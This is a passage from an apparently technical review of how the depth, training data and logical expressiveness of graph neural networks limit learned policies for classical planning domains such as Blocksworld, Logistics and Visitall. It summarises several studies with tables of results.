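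Lower accuracy at greater depths comes from training or capacity. With skip connections, a deeper network can compute whatever a shallower one can, because the extra layers could pass every vector on unchanged. If its training accuracy is lower than the shallower network's, training has failed to find suitable weights. If only its test accuracy is lower, it has failed to generalise. A plain GCN cannot pass vectors on unchanged, because each layer averages each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors, so the design itself may lose information.

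Gaps in the training data can also make a network inaccurate at long distances, even when it has enough layers. Carotti and colleagues trained two ten-layer networks to output distances from a source on graphs of 40 to 60 nodes. When the training data contained distances only up to 5, the networks were off by about 3 at a distance of 8. When it contained distances up to 8, the same kinds of network were accurate. Ten layers were enough in both cases, so the first failure came from the distances missing in training.

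## Length of a plan and distance between objects

A planning network can carry out a plan of 1,000 actions with far fewer than 1,000 layers. It chooses one action at a time and runs again from its first layer after each action changes the state. It therefore needs only enough layers for information to travel the distance through the graph required to choose one action, regardless of the plan's length.

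Suppose a robot with two grippers has to move 40 balls from one room to the next. The shortest plan has 119 actions: 20 trips of five actions each (two pick-ups, a move and two drops) and 19 moves back. Each action depends only on where the robot is, what it is holding and whether any balls are left to move, so the few layers that are enough for 40 balls are also enough for 4,000.

*ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) tests neural networks whose layers alternate between the facts and the actions of a problem. In its Triangle Tireworld task, a car drives from one corner of a triangular road network to another. Every drive has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre, and only some locations have a spare. The safest route follows the outer edge, where every location has one. Neural networks with two fact layers, trained on road networks of sizes 1 to 3, reached the goal in all 30 runs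 at size 20, taking 118 actions on average. A local rule is enough here because the car only needs to move to a neighbouring location that has a spare and is next to another location with one.

A network's reach also differs from lookahead, which means working out the consequences of the next few actions. Toyer and colleagues compared their networks with SSiPP, a planner that repeatedly solves subproblems with a horizon of three actions. SSiPP never succeeded within three hours on any road network of size 13 or above.

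### Three value functions

Ståhlberg and colleagues wrote out the optimal value V\* for simplified versions of several planning domains. In Gripper, the task is to take one particular ball to a target room. If there are two rooms and the ball is not yet in the target room,

V\* = P + 3B + D + 2G + F

where each letter is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- P: the ball is in the same room as the robot.
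- B: the ball is in the other room.
- D: the robot is in the target room.
- G: the robot is not in the target room.
- F: the robot has no free gripper and is not carrying the ball.

If the robot is in the target room with a free gripper and the ball is in the other room, V\* is 4, because the robot must move, pick up the ball, move back and drop it. If its grippers are full, it needs one more action, and V\* is never more than 5. These conditions involve only the ball, two rooms and the grippers, so other balls don't change V\*.

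In the two examples from earlier sections, however, V\* depends on a distance between objects. In Visitall with one target cell, V\* is a distance. For clearing a block with k others on top, V\* is 2k − 1, plus one if the gripper is already holding something, so the network has to compute k, the number of edges from the target block to the top of its tower.

| Task | Small instance | V\* | Large instance | V\* |
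|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, one ball | 2 balls, robot in target room | 4 | 400 balls, robot in target room | 4 |
| Visitall, one target | Opposite corners of a 4 × 4 grid | 6 | Opposite corners of a 40 × 40 grid | 78 |
| Clearing a block | 3 blocks on top | 5 | 70 blocks on top | 139 |

Ståhlberg and colleagues give a limit of 2L edges for their design, which is 60 with 30 layers. (The stricter count given earlier is 58, because the first layer only takes in the facts.) Opposite corners of a 31 × 31 grid are 60 edges apart and so within the limit, but those of a 32 × 32 grid are 62 apart and out of reach. For a tower, the limit is 60 blocks on top of the target, where V\* is 119. Beyond these limits, a network can still be right if it can infer the distance from something else, such as the total number of cells. The optimal plans for the 12 Visitall instances in their test had 93 moves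 in total, an average of fewer than eight, which is well below the limit.

V\* can also exceed a network's reach without causing difficulty. In Transport, a truck must fetch and deliver a package. If the truck is 40 road sections from the package and the package is 40 from its destination, V\* is 82: 80 drives, one loading and one unloading. The network only has to find the two distances of 40, both within its reach, and add them.

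### Exact values and directions

The greedy policy only compares next states, so it doesn't need exact values. In a corridor, moving towards the exit lowers V\* by 1 and moving away raises it by 1. The values of the two next states differ by 2, so errors smaller than 1 never change the choice. Much larger errors are also harmless if they preserve the order. For example, a network that output 2V\* or √V\* would make the same moves as one that output V\*.

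Visitall provides some evidence that trained networks work this way. Ståhlberg and colleagues tried to use a linear formula to recover the true distance from a network's internal values. The error was 0.06 on the training instances and 1.91 on the larger test instances, yet the policy solved all the test instances optimally. They concluded that the network ordered the distances well, although its values were not linear in the distance.

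Preserving the order still requires information about the exit. Suppose a corridor has 101 identical cells, with the robot in the middle one and the exit at either the left or the right end, 50 cells away. A 30-layer network computes the move from the vector of the robot's cell, which depends only on the 30-hop neighbourhood. That neighbourhood is the same in both cases, so the network outputs the same move, which is wrong in one of them. The direction of the exit is a single bit, much less information than the exact distance, but determining it still requires information from 50 edges away.

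A policy that always goes left from such cells never reaches an exit on the right. Even if it turns round at the left end, it goes left again as soon as that end is out of reach. A policy that moves at random wherever it has no information, and turns back near the wrong end, needs about 1,200 moves on average to come within 30 cells of the exit, compared with 20 by the direct route. A value network with a readout has twice the reach, but it fails to determine the exit's direction in the same way in the 125-cell corridor described earlier.

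Toyer and colleagues tested this kind of choice with a problem in which a robot starts where two one-way chains of K locations begin. The goal is at the end of one chain, and the robot cannot turn back, so only its first move matters. They trained networks with one to four fact layers on chains of length 1 to 5 and tested them on the same problems.

| Fact layers | Chain lengths with success in all 30 runs | Chain lengths with success in only 14 runs |
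|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 5 |

The networks succeeded in every run when they had at least K fact layers, and in just under half of runs when they had fewer, which is about what guessing a side would give. They were tested on the same problems they were trained on, so a failure to generalise cannot explain the result.

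The same thing happens in Blocksworld. Suppose there are two towers of 63 blocks, and the goal is to clear the bottom block of one of them. The gripper can take the top block from either tower. One tower then has 62 blocks and the other 63, and every type of 30-hop neighbourhood occurs equally often whichever tower the gripper chose. An anonymous network with 30 layers and a readout therefore gives both next states the same value. A wrong choice only adds moves to the plan, because the gripper can put the block on the table and continue.

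In their paper on learning without supervision, Ståhlberg and colleagues explain that some domains require distances "to determine in which direction to move", for example towards the nearest reward. They add that a learned policy may fail even at clearing a block if there are far more blocks above it than layers in the network.

### Local signs of the right direction

Sometimes the state contains a nearby clue to the right direction. In CosaNostra Pizza, another task used by Toyer and colleagues, a driver takes a pizza past a row of toll booths to a customer and then returns to the shop. An operator the driver did not pay on the way out may crush the car on the way back, so the best policy is to pay every operator once, on the way out. With 50 booths, this takes about 150 actions, and the shop and the customer are far beyond the reach of a network with two fact layers.

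Toyer and colleagues trained a network with so few non-zero weights that they could read its rule for choosing a direction. On the way to the customer, the choice between the two neighbouring booths comes down to comparing

−1.10 × (number of payments there) − 0.61 × (1 if the booth is open, 0 if not)

The booth ahead scores 0, and the booth behind, which the driver has already paid, scores −1.71. The higher score wins, so the driver goes forward. The payments serve as a trail, and the network needs no information about how far away the customer is. (The number of payments is an additional input that records past actions, but whether a booth is open is part of the state itself.)

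Clues can also come from the way people generate test problems. In a version of Blocksworld where blocks may slip from the gripper, ASNets without additional inputs failed on only two of the test instances, which had up to 40 blocks. Toyer and colleagues suggest that a random tower usually has two blocks near the top that do not belong together in the goal. A network can therefore correctly start taking the tower apart without information about the blocks further down.

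### How the choice of graph changes distances

The number of layers a task needs also depends on how the graph represents the state. Müller and colleagues' translation makes each fact a node, which doubles the distances between objects.

ASNets use a graph with a node for every fact that could become true and every action that could become possible, and an edge between each action and every fact in its conditions or effects. Going from one cell to the next takes two edges, for example from at(c1) through move(c1, c2) to at(c2). An ASNet handles both edges with one action layer and one fact layer, so it needed K fact layers for a chain of K locations. *Action Schema Networks* (2017), the first paper on the design, had already noted that depth limits the network when some facts are connected only through long chains of actions.

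The edges of the object graph depend on the current state, while those of an ASNet depend on the possible actions and stay the same as the state changes. Two blocks in different towers have no path between them in the object graph if no current or goal facts link them. In an ASNet they are close, because the gripper could put one on the other. All pick-up actions also share the condition that the gripper is empty, so that fact connects them much as a virtual node would. These short paths do not help a network find the top of a particular tower, because it still has to follow the tower from block to block.

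The object graph can also contain misleading shortcuts. Suppose a truck carrying a package is in the middle of a long road, and the destination is 100 road sections away at one end. The truck's location shares a fact with the truck, the truck shares one with the package, and the package shares a goal fact with the destination, so the destination is only three edges from the truck's location. But this path is the same whichever way the truck should drive. The network needs enough layers to reach the radius at which situations that call for different actions begin to differ, and this radius can be much greater than the distance between the objects named in the goal.

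### Classes of planning problems

*What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) sorts planning problems by the depth and breadth of the network that a policy needs. Breadth, which is different from width, is the largest number of objects that one vector describes together, so a network of breadth 2 can hold a vector for every pair of objects. For goals that consist of a single fact, the paper identifies three classes of problems.

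| Depth | Breadth | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Gripper | The robot can go directly from any room to any other |
| Grows with the instance | Fixed | Blocksworld | Each block on top of the target adds a step |
| Grows with the instance | Grows with the instance | Sokoban | Boxes block the way, and no simple rule gives the order in which to move them |

The classification comes from working backwards from the goal. To clear block B when A is on top of it, the last action must be to lift A off B. For that, A must be clear and the gripper must be empty, so these conditions become the new goals. If another block is on A, the same rule applies one level up the tower. The breadth depends on how many conditions the policy must preserve while it achieves the next one. In Blocksworld it must preserve only one, because A has to stay clear while the gripper puts down whatever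 it is holding. In Sokoban, the number has no fixed limit.

Mao and colleagues prove that a network can carry out this backward search with a depth proportional to the length of the plan. It can use fewer layers if a small network can select the right rule at each step, because the depth then depends only on the number of levels in the tree of subgoals. If every rule has b subgoals that need further work, a plan of T actions has about log_b T levels. With two such subgoals per rule, a plan of 1,000 actions has about 10 levels. For a tower of blocks, the depth is still proportional to the length of the plan, because the tree of subgoals is essentially a single chain.

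These proofs give upper bounds, meaning they show that a network of a certain size is enough but not that a smaller one must fail. "Grows with the instance" therefore describes the networks built in the proofs. The evidence that some tasks need more layers comes from neighbourhood arguments like the ones above.

The class also depends on how people define the domain. Mao and colleagues list Logistics, in which vehicles deliver packages, among the problems whose depth grows, but Ståhlberg and colleagues say that optimal plans for a single package have a small maximum length. In the standard version, trucks drive directly between any two places in a city and planes fly directly between any two airports, so 12 actions are always enough to deliver one package, and a fixed depth should also be enough. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, trucks have to find a route through a network of cities,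 and the depth has to grow with the route's length.

Those experiments compared shallow networks with deeper ones on three tasks. In Assembly3, a policy has to pick three matching objects in turn, which takes two steps of backward reasoning however many objects there are. In Logistics and Blocksworld, the deeper network ran more layers on larger instances. All the networks trained on instances with about 10 objects.

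| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success | 3, 7, 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clearing a block, average plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clearing a block, average plan length | 4, 6, 8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

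Two layers were enough for Assembly3 at every size. With the depth fixed at three layers, the Blocksworld policy still cleared the target block every time, because putting any clear blocks on the table eventually works, but with 50 blocks its plans were more than four times as long. At the same depth in Logistics, a truck that took a wrong turn usually could not get back, because most roads were one-way.

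## How learned policies fare on larger planning instances

In three studies, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner trained 30-layer networks on small planning instances and tested them on larger ones. The policies solved every test instance in many domains and failed in a few. Long distances in the graph plausibly caused some failures, but others occurred where every relevant object was only a few edges away.

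### Learning from optimal values

In the first study, Ståhlberg and colleagues trained networks of width 32 to reproduce V\* on up to 40,000 states from small instances. They trained five networks for each of eleven tasks and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation instances. Every instance had a single fact as its goal, such as one package being at a particular place.

The test instances had more objects than the training instances. Blocksworld went from at most 9 objects to between 12 and 17, Transport from at most 39 to as many as 77, and Visitall from at most 102 to as many as 326. The policy acted greedily for at most 100 steps, and nothing prevented it from revisiting states.

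The networks with maximum aggregation solved all 306 test instances, 300 of them with optimal plans. But the distances were short. In six of the eleven tasks, optimal plans never exceed a small fixed length. In the other five (two versions of Blocksworld, Transport, Rovers and Visitall), plans get longer as distances grow, but the optimal plans for their 80 test instances averaged only 8 actions. The study shows that trained networks can use distances correctly on graphs larger than those in training, but it does not test distances beyond 30 edges.

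All six plans that were longer than necessary came from the Rovers domain. Optimal plans there averaged just over four actions, so the number of layers is unlikely to explain the extra length.

### Learning without having to be optimal

The second study used standard competition problems, most of which have goals with many facts. Finding shortest plans for such goals is NP-hard in several of the domains, including Blocksworld, so a network of fixed size is unlikely to output V\* correctly on instances of every size. Ståhlberg and colleagues therefore used a weaker training target. For each state s that is not a goal, the main penalty is

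max( 0, 1 + min V(s′) − V(s) )

where the minimum covers all next states s′. The penalty is zero if some next state has a value at least 1 lower than V(s), which is enough for a greedy policy to make progress. Two smaller penalties keep V(s) between V\*(s) and twice V\*(s), so training still uses optimal values, but only as loose bounds.

Ståhlberg and colleagues ran each policy first greedily and then with a rule against revisiting states. Each run ended after 1,000 steps.

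| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in tests | Test instances | Solved greedily | Solved when avoiding visited states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 4–7 | 9–17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Delivery | 12–20 | 29–85 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Gripper | 8–12 | 16–46 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Miconic | 3–18 | 21–90 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Visitall | 4–16 | 25–121 | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Spanner\* | 6–33 | 22–320 | 41 | 24 | 30 |
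| Reward | 9–100 | 225–625 | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Logistics | 5–18 | 15–37 | 28 | 0 | 17 |

In Delivery, an agent carries objects across an empty grid one at a time, and in Miconic a lift takes passengers to their floors. In Reward, an agent collects all the rewards in a grid while avoiding certain cells. Spanner\* is a version of Spanner in which the agent can also walk back.

Plans averaged about 40 actions in Blocksworld and 61 in Miconic. Both averages exceed the number of layers, which is not a problem when each action depends only on nearby facts. Most plans were also close to optimal, although training did not require this.

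Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute the failures in Reward and Spanner\* to the distance to the nearest reward or the exit, which can exceed the number of layers. They argue that the policy fails in Logistics because it needs a kind of logical feature that GNNs cannot compute at any depth.

### Why avoiding visited states raises coverage

A deterministic greedy policy always makes the same choice in a given state, so if it returns to an earlier state, it repeats the same loop until it runs out of steps.

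For example, suppose the learned values in a long corridor send a robot left from cell c50 and right from cell c49. The robot then moves back and forth between these two cells. If it is not allowed to revisit cells, it cannot return to c50, so it continues to c48 and on to the left end. If the exit is there, the robot reaches it even though the network had no information about where the exit was. If the exit is at the right end, the robot gets stuck at the left end because it has no unvisited cell to move to.

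In other domains, the agent is less likely to get stuck. In Reward, the state includes which rewards are left, so collecting one makes every cell available again. The agent can then reach the remaining rewards by luck on a long walk through unvisited states.

The list is memory outside the network, so higher coverage with the list does not mean that the network has computed the missing distances. A policy that uses the list can still wander a lot. On 15 Logistics instances for which an ordinary planner found optimal plans, the policy needed 244 actions on average, compared with 25 for the optimal plans.

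### Learning by policy gradients

The third study, which Ståhlberg and colleagues presented in 2023 and posted online in December 2025, trained networks to output a probability for each possible next state. Training adjusted these probabilities to lower the expected number of actions to the goal. One version based each adjustment on a single next state drawn at random, and the other used all possible next states. The networks were the same size as in the second study.

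The test set had 220 instances from ten domains, with a limit of 10,000 steps. A policy either drew its moves at random according to the learned probabilities or always took the most probable move to an unvisited state. The second method solved 193 instances after training on all next states, including every instance of Delivery, Gripper, Miconic, Visitall and two versions of Blocksworld. The 27 unsolved instances came from the other four domains.

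| Domain (test instances) | One next state, random moves | One next state, most probable move | All next states, random moves | All next states, most probable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (15) | 13 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| Spanner (22) | 18 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Logistics (22) | 3 | 17 | 0 | 8 |
| Grid (14) | 5 | 10 | 6 | 11 |

Ståhlberg and colleagues again attribute the failures in Reward to distance, because the nearest reward can be too far away for the agent to move towards it. They attribute the failures in Logistics and in Grid, where an agent uses keys to open locked doors, to logical expressiveness and to the conflict between finding shortest plans and working on all instances.

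The result of 17 in Logistics depends heavily on the rule against revisiting states. On the 15 instances with known optimal plans, this policy took about 1,590 actions on average, while the optimal plans took about 21.

### Two variables or three

Ståhlberg and colleagues separate failures of logic from failures of depth using C₂, which is first-order logic with counting quantifiers and at most two variables, x and y. A formula may use each variable again once its old value no longer matters. For example, the earlier formula P₃(x), for a walk of three edges from x to a marked node, needs only two variables:

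∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ ∃x ( E(y,x) ∧ ∃y ( E(x,y) ∧ T(y) ) ) )

Detecting a longer walk requires more layers, but two variables are still enough to describe it. An anonymous network cannot distinguish two graphs that satisfy the same C₂ formulas, however many layers it has, so adding layers will not help with a task that requires C₃, the corresponding logic with three variables.

Logistics illustrates the difference. Suppose two cities each have a depot and a market. In each city, a truck carrying one package is at the depot, and the market is the destination of one of the packages. The packages are either both in the right city or both in the wrong one. If they are in the right city, each truck only has to drive to the market and unload its package. Otherwise, the packages also have to be flown to the other city.

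If we ignore the planes, the facts connect each package to its truck, the truck to the depot, the depot to the city, the city to the market, and the market to the package destined for it. These connections form two rings of five objects in the first case and a single ring of ten in the second. Every object has the same kinds of neighbours in both cases, so an anonymous network gives the same output for both at any depth. A formula could tell them apart by following the chain from a package to a market and checking that the market is that package's destination. This takes three variables, two to follow the chain and one to keep track of the package.

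This also explains why the first study's policies solved all eight Logistics instances. Only one package in each instance had a destination, so a formula could identify the package by its destination and did not need a third variable to keep track of it. In the second study, half of each starting vector was random, which could in principle distinguish the two kinds of ring, but the greedy policies still solved none of the 28 instances.

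The policy-gradient study supports this diagnosis but also shows that a lack of expressiveness was only part of the problem. When Ståhlberg and colleagues added facts stating whether each package was in its destination city, coverage in Logistics rose from 36% to 91% without more layers. It reached 100% after they also changed the training objective from the number of actions to the probability of reaching the goal without entering a cycle.

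Rovers needs three variables for a different reason. Each rover has its own map, given by facts of the form can-traverse(r, x, y), which means that rover r can go from x to y. A formula for a rover's distance to a soil sample therefore has to refer to r, x and y together at each step. In a network, the vector at each location would have to store a separate distance for every rover and match each distance to its rover.

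Ståhlberg and colleagues tested this explanation with a simpler domain, Vacuum, in which one of several robots must clean a dirty spot. They made three versions, each with 20 test instances whose optimal plans had between 6 and 12 actions. When all robots shared one map, the network solved all 20 optimally. When each robot had its own map, it solved 4 optimally in the version with at most five robots and 1 in the version with no limit on their number. The network had 30 layers, so distance was not the obstacle in any version. The shared map makes the robot's name in each fact redundant, which reduces the number of variables from three to two.

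The number of variables needed can also depend on how people describe a problem. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* considers an agent that must reach a cell in a grid with obstacles. C₂ is enough if each cell is an object, but not if the objects are row and column numbers, because checking whether the agent can move from column x to column x′ in row y involves three objects.

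However, these planning networks cannot distinguish some states that C₂ can. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) gives a counterexample with two objects, a and b, and one kind of fact, q. The goal is q(a,b) and q(b,a). One state contains these two facts, so V\* is 0, while the other contains q(a,a) and q(b,b), so V\* is 2. A C₂ formula can distinguish the states by expressing that some goal fact is missing. The network cannot distinguish them because each object receives messages only from facts that mention it in first or second place, and these messages are the same in both states.

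Chen tried 100,000 random weight settings for a 30-layer network, and the two outputs never differed by more than 1%. Training on just these two states for 10,000 steps did not bring the average error below 1, the error from answering 1 for both. The failure occurs at a distance of one edge. Chen suggests representing each fact about two objects as a labeled edge between them, which lets a network compare the current and goal facts for the same pair. The newer networks by Aichmüller and colleagues avoid the problem by marking each goal fact as already true or still false.

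Methods that learn explicit rules instead of networks can have the same logical limit as graph neural networks without the limit on distance. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, point out that two-variable logic also limits the features in earlier symbolic methods. However, one of their example features uses the relation "somewhere above" to count all the blocks above a target block, so the count is correct for a tower of any height.

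### How strong the case for depth is

The strongest evidence that depth matters comes from Spanner\*, whose test set included corridors of more than 100 locations with the exit at the far end. In this design, a network with thirty layers and a readout can measure distances of at most 58 edges, so no weights let it measure the whole distance directly. In a related test, adding facts that directly link each location to all later ones raised coverage to 100% with only two layers. But a network could sometimes choose the right direction by measuring the distance from the near end, so the 58-edge limit does not prove that every failed instance was impossible to solve.

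The case is weaker for Reward. The largest test grids had 25 × 25 cells, and opposite corners of an empty grid are 48 edges apart. This is more than 30 but less than 58, so a value network could in principle compute the distance by combining information in the readout. Detours around forbidden cells may make the path longer, but the published results do not include the distance to the nearest reward at the points where policies failed.

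Training also had a large effect at the same depth. In the second study, Ståhlberg and colleagues tried a loss that penalises any difference between V(s) and 1 + min V(s′). This raised greedy coverage in Reward from 3 to 7 of the 15 instances, but lowered it in Blocksworld from all 20 to none. In the policy-gradient study, choosing the most probable unvisited state solved 6 Reward instances after one kind of training and 12 after the other. Depth cannot explain these differences, although it may still explain the instances that no policy solved.

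Another possible cause is the range of distances in training. The training grids for Reward had at most 10 × 10 cells, so two cells were at most 18 edges apart unless obstacles forced a detour. Experiments by Carotti and colleagues showed that networks can fail at distances missing from the training data even when they have enough layers. If this happened in Reward, problems could begin soon after 18 edges, well before either limit on depth.

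A cleaner test would place a single reward at a chosen distance in a grid of fixed size and compare networks with, say, 10, 20, 30 and 40 layers. The training data would include all the distances in the test, and the policy would run without a list of visited states. If depth is the cause, the distance at which the policy starts to fail should increase with the number of layers. A second set of networks, all with 40 layers, could train on different ranges of distances. If the training range is the cause, the distance at which the policy starts to fail should change with that range instead.

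Toyer and colleagues came close to this design with their one-way chains, because they varied both the number of layers and the distance. The three studies by Ståhlberg and colleagues kept the number of layers at 30 in their main comparisons and changed several other things at once between training and testing.

In the policy-gradient study, policies for the original Spanner domain failed on instances with more spanners or nuts than in training. Distance was not the cause, because corridors had at most 20 locations in both training and testing, and 30 layers were enough to cross them. When Ståhlberg and colleagues replaced the learned value estimates used in training with exact ones stored in a table, coverage rose to 100%. They concluded that the original training had not sampled enough dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

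### Lookahead in newer policies

More recent policies solve much larger instances by combining a network with a limited search. The method of Aichmüller and colleagues searches outwards from the current state before every decision, keeping a new state only if it makes some fact true for the first time in the search. The network then scores the states that were kept, and the policy jumps to the best one, which may be many actions away.

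Whenever the robot enters a new cell in a corridor, the fact that it is at that cell becomes true for the first time. The search therefore reaches both ends, however long the corridor is. If the search finds a goal state, the network only has to recognise it, without measuring the distance to it.

This is slow on large instances because they have so many facts. For example, 488 blocks give more than 237,000 possible facts of the form on(x, y) between different blocks. Aichmüller and colleagues therefore compare simplified facts, which replace every object but one with its type. The fact on(b1, b2) becomes "b1 is on a block" and "a block is on b2", so the number of simplified facts grows only in proportion to the number of objects. Goal facts keep all their objects.

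Aichmüller and colleagues trained the method on Blocksworld instances with up to 20 blocks and tested it on the 900 instances of the 2023 competition, 90 in each of ten domains. They compared it with a network policy that chooses one action at a time and with LAMA, a classical planner based on search.

| Domain | Network, one action at a time | Network with lookahead | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 76 | 90 | 57 |
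| Spanner | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Transport | 74 | 86 | 72 |
| Satellite | 51 | 88 | 90 |
| Rovers | 27 | 67 | 78 |
| Sokoban | 13–14 with either network | 13 | 44 |
| All ten domains | 519 | 668 | 586 |

The one-action policy solved every Spanner instance, whereas the earlier greedy policies failed on many Spanner\* instances. One difference is that the agent in Spanner can only move forward, so it only has to decide whether to pick up a spanner before moving on, without finding out which way the exit is.

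Lookahead helped most in Rovers and Satellite, where policies need features beyond C₂. It lets the policy jump past intermediate states, so the network no longer has to make the choices that depended on these features. The policy with lookahead also had 60 minutes per instance instead of 15, and both network policies excluded visited states. The gains therefore come from several sources and do not measure the effect of depth alone.

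Search can also make up for a shallow network. Distincter, in the same paper's table, guides a full search with networks of only three or four layers. It solved 589 instances, slightly more than LAMA. Unlike a greedy policy, a full search can backtrack when the network's estimate is wrong.

### One round or eight

Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, measured how the number of Weisfeiler-Leman iterations affects a different kind of learned planner. This planner runs the Weisfeiler-Leman test on a graph of the state, counts the nodes with each label, and uses a linear formula to estimate the distance to the goal from these counts, which then guides a search. The number of iterations corresponds to the number of layers in a GNN.

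Chen combined one to eight iterations with different settings for the rest of the planner. This gave 1,152 configurations and up to 1,036,800 planning runs on the same 900 competition instances, each run limited to one minute. The table shows the highest coverage for each number of iterations. The Blocksworld and Transport results may come from different configurations than the totals.

| Iterations | All domains (900) | Blocksworld (90) | Transport (90) |
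|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 447 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 421 | 66 | 42 |
| 3 | 404 | 66 | 38 |
| 4 | 410 | 57 | 37 |
| 5 | 400 | 58 | 37 |
| 6 | 396 | 55 | 35 |
| 7 | 402 | 55 | 35 |
| 8 | 400 | 52 | 36 |

A single iteration gave the best total, mainly because more iterations take longer to compute, so the search examines fewer states in a minute. Variants of the test that can distinguish more graphs also did worse, with totals of at most 314. Chen concludes that the best settings keep running time low rather than maximise expressive power.

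More iterations also produce more labels that never occurred in training, and the planner ignores these. For example, if objects in the training instances have at most five neighbours, an object with six gets an unknown label after one iteration. Its neighbours get unknown labels in the next iteration, and the unknown labels spread further with each one after that. Extra iterations can therefore make the estimate less useful on larger instances, even though they let it use information from more distant objects.

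A second iteration helped in Blocksworld, perhaps because the graph represents each fact as a node. After one iteration, a block's label reflects the kinds of facts that mention it. After two, the label of the fact on(x, y) can also reflect the other facts about x and y, such as whether either block still has to move.

The same representation doubles the distances between objects, so even eight iterations carry information across only four steps from object to object. Within that range, more iterations brought no net benefit under a one-minute time limit, but the results do not cover distances of 30 edges or more, where the policies of Ståhlberg and colleagues reach their limit.

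## Repeating a learned layer on longer paths

A recurrent graph neural network applies one layer repeatedly, with the same weights each time. The trained network can therefore run for more rounds on a larger graph. With 99 rounds, information can cross a corridor of 100 cells, and with 9,999 rounds it can cross one of 10,000. The number of rounds still limits how far information can travel, but the user can choose that number for each graph.

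Repeating the layer on longer paths increases running time. Every round updates every cell, so carrying a signal from one end of a corridor of n cells to the other takes about n² updates. A planning policy has to repeat this for every action, so a plan that crosses the corridor takes about n³ updates.

| Cells | Rounds | Cell updates for one run | Cell updates for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
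| 100 | 99 | 9,900 | about 1 million |
| 1,000 | 999 | 999,000 | about 1 billion |
| 10,000 | 9,999 | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |

A policy may fail only because it runs too few rounds. In Mao and colleagues' Logistics experiments, running more layers on larger instances was enough to solve them. But more rounds help only if the layer has learned a step that stays correct when the network repeats it more often than in training.

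### How errors grow with repetition

Suppose a learned layer copies the Bellman-Ford step, except that every result is 1% too high. A value that passes through 100 rounds then grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. The estimated length of a path with 100 edges of weight 1 grows by a smaller factor, because only the first edge's weight passes through all 100 rounds, and each later edge's weight passes through one fewer. The estimate is 1.01 + 1.01² + … + 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 172, instead of 100.

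| True distance | Estimate if each round is 1% too high | Estimate if each round is 1% too low |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 172 | 63 |
| 300 | 1,898 | 94 |

If each round's output is 1% too low, the estimates never exceed 99, however long the path is. They still increase with distance, so a greedy policy could in principle move in the right direction. But at a distance of 300, the estimates for neighbouring cells differ by only about 0.05, and a small irregular error could reverse their order.

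Unnecessary rounds can also make the estimates less accurate. If each node counts itself as a neighbour and every result is 1% too low, each extra round lowers all the estimates by another 1%, so they approach zero. If every result is 1% too high, the estimates settle, because the minimum selects a new estimate from the source's direction over an old one that has grown.

### Distances missing from the training data

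An out-of-range test uses distances longer than any in training. A network can fail such a test even when it has enough layers. Carotti and colleagues trained two ten-layer networks on distances up to 5, one using ordinary message passing and the other GPS, which can relate nodes at any distance regardless of its depth. Both were almost exact up to a distance of 5, but beyond it their errors grew roughly linearly with distance. A network that answered 5 for every greater distance would produce the same pattern.

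For a larger test, Carotti and colleagues used random graphs of 300 to 350 nodes, with an average of six neighbours per node. They trained on distances up to 21 and tested on distances up to 40. Training and test graphs had the same range of sizes, so a change in size could not explain the errors. Every network ran 30 rounds on the original graph, which is enough for distances of 22 to 30 but not for 31 to 40 without some shortcut.

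| Network | Error at 22 to 30 edges | Error beyond 30 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Deep: 30 layers with separate weights | Rises as soon as distances exceed 21 | High |
| Recurrent: one layer, run 30 times | Lower than for the deep network | Grows roughly in a straight line |
| Hierarchical recurrent: also runs 6 rounds on a smaller, merged copy of the graph | Lowest, and still below 1.0 at 30 edges | Lowest, with slower growth |

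A hierarchical network with separate weights in each layer also got worse immediately beyond 21 edges. Using the same weights in every round therefore seems to explain the better results between 22 and 30 edges. A deep network can learn a different rule for each layer, and training doesn't force those rules to work at greater distances.

Carotti and colleagues then ran the recurrent networks for 42 rounds without retraining them. The plain recurrent network improved at long distances but became less accurate at the distances it had trained on, so repeating its step changed answers that were already correct. A version that also made predictions partway through was more stable at short distances but improved little at long ones. The hierarchical recurrent network stayed accurate at short distances and had the lowest errors at long ones.

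They report exact errors for another test, based on the source-distance task in the ECHO benchmark. The training graphs still contained nodes more than 21 edges from the source, but the loss ignored the outputs at those nodes.

| Network | Average error at 1 to 21 edges | Average error at 22 to 40 edges |
|---|---|---|
| A-DGN | 0.18 | 5.18 |
| DRew | 0.58 | 8.69 |
| GPS | 0.34 | 7.10 |
| GRIT | 0.46 | 6.80 |
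| Hierarchical recurrent | 0.05 | 0.23 |

GPS and GRIT connect all pairs of nodes, yet their errors rose about 15- to 20-fold. A-DGN is recurrent but ran no extra rounds in this test, so part of its error may come from nodes it could not reach. The hierarchical recurrent network did much worse when predicting eccentricity (the distance to the farthest node). Its average error was 3.1 within the training range and 7.4 beyond it, where each of the other networks averaged more than 10.

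### Training graphs that force the right step

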